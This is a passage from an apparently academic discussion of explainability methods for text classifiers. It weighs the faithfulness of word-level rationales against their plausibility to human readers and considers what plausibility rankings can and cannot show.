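If training makes the classifier rely on "disappointed" instead of "Iran", then highlighting "disappointed" is both faithful and plausible, and the ethical objection no longer applies. But the results don't establish that this happened. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a perfectly faithful extraction method. Sufficiency improved in most of their tests, as expected after training on rationales alone. Comprehensiveness fell in six of nine, meaning that deleting LIME's top words affected the prediction slightly less than before. The classifiers may have learned to use the human rationales while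 still relying on their other cues.

They also ran no human study, arguing that it would only repeat the annotators' work. The UNIREX study is a reason to doubt this, because its participants gave the lowest ratings to a method that matched gold rationales well.

Training the classifier instead of the extraction method is not a safeguard in itself, because Pruthi and colleagues also trained the classifier. Their penalty acted directly on the attention weights that people saw, whereas the training that Resck and colleagues propose does not use LIME's scores.

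An experiment on images suggests that this difference matters. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers to recognise items of clothing on unrelated backgrounds. They added misleading cues, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the label in up to 95% of the training images. The cues were random in the test images, so a classifier that relied on them would make more mistakes.

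Training that pushed the explanations toward the clothing raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the classifiers rely more on the clothing. This second approach is closer to training on human rationales, so the result favours Resck and colleagues' method over training the explanations directly. But the second approach worked less well when the cue was a tint over the whole image, because removing the background left the tint on the clothing. A text classifier would have the same problem if annotators marked a phrase that contained the spurious word, such as "disappointing film about Iran".

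### Comparing only faithful methods

Plausibility could instead be used to choose between equally faithful methods. Resck and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2022), who argue that if two explanations are equally correct, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable. Systems such as FRESH seem suited to this comparison because their final classifier receives only the selected words.

However, the part that selects those words can still hide the real reason. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that has learned to imitate human rationales. It could classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the final classifier. "Iran" would then have determined the result, even though the final classifier never received it.

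The positions of the selected words can also carry information about the label. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict a system's decisions from these positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 69% for Lei and colleagues' model and 54% for FRESH, where guessing would give 50%. Nothing in the design prevents the final classifiers from using the positions, but these scores don't prove that they do, since opinions may be more common in some parts of a review.

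Jacovi and Goldberg propose instead that the classifier first label the whole text, and that the selector then look for words that produce the same label on their own. The selector can no longer influence the decision, but "Iran" and "disappointed" would both pass this check, as the first table shows. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the selected words support the decision, not that they include all the evidence for it. If people then chose between the two rationales, they would probably pick "disappointed" and not notice that "Iran" also produces the label.

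Plausibility makes sense as a tiebreaker when two methods select the same words and differ only in layout, or when changing either selection affects the model equally. Showing that two methods are equally faithful is harder with large language models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that these models may keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted, which makes word-deletion tests unreliable.

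*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. But people can easily understand that a classifier called a review negative because of the word "Iran" and still think that is a terrible reason.

### Claims a plausibility ranking can support

A plausibility ranking is evidence about readers. If most raters prefer method B to method A, B's rationales probably make more sense to people like them, at least for similar texts and classifiers. That can be enough to choose a method when readers will check the evidence themselves, for example when they review passages in a hospital record that may justify a diagnosis code. For that use, it doesn't matter whether the passages caused the classifier's prediction.

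The same ranking can't show that B describes the classifier more accurately, that the classifier has sensible reasons, or that A is faulty. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale from a language model shows an ability to generate rationales, not to identify the source of a decision. A rationale that passes faithfulness tests can still be unconvincing, as the lawyers' verdicts on human rights cases showed.

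Researchers could make a ranking more informative by planting a spurious word in the training data, confirming that the classifier relies on it, and reporting ratings separately for texts where that word determines the label. On those texts, a faithful method should highlight the planted word and receive lower plausibility ratings. If a method's ratings stay high, researchers should check whether its rationales omit the word.
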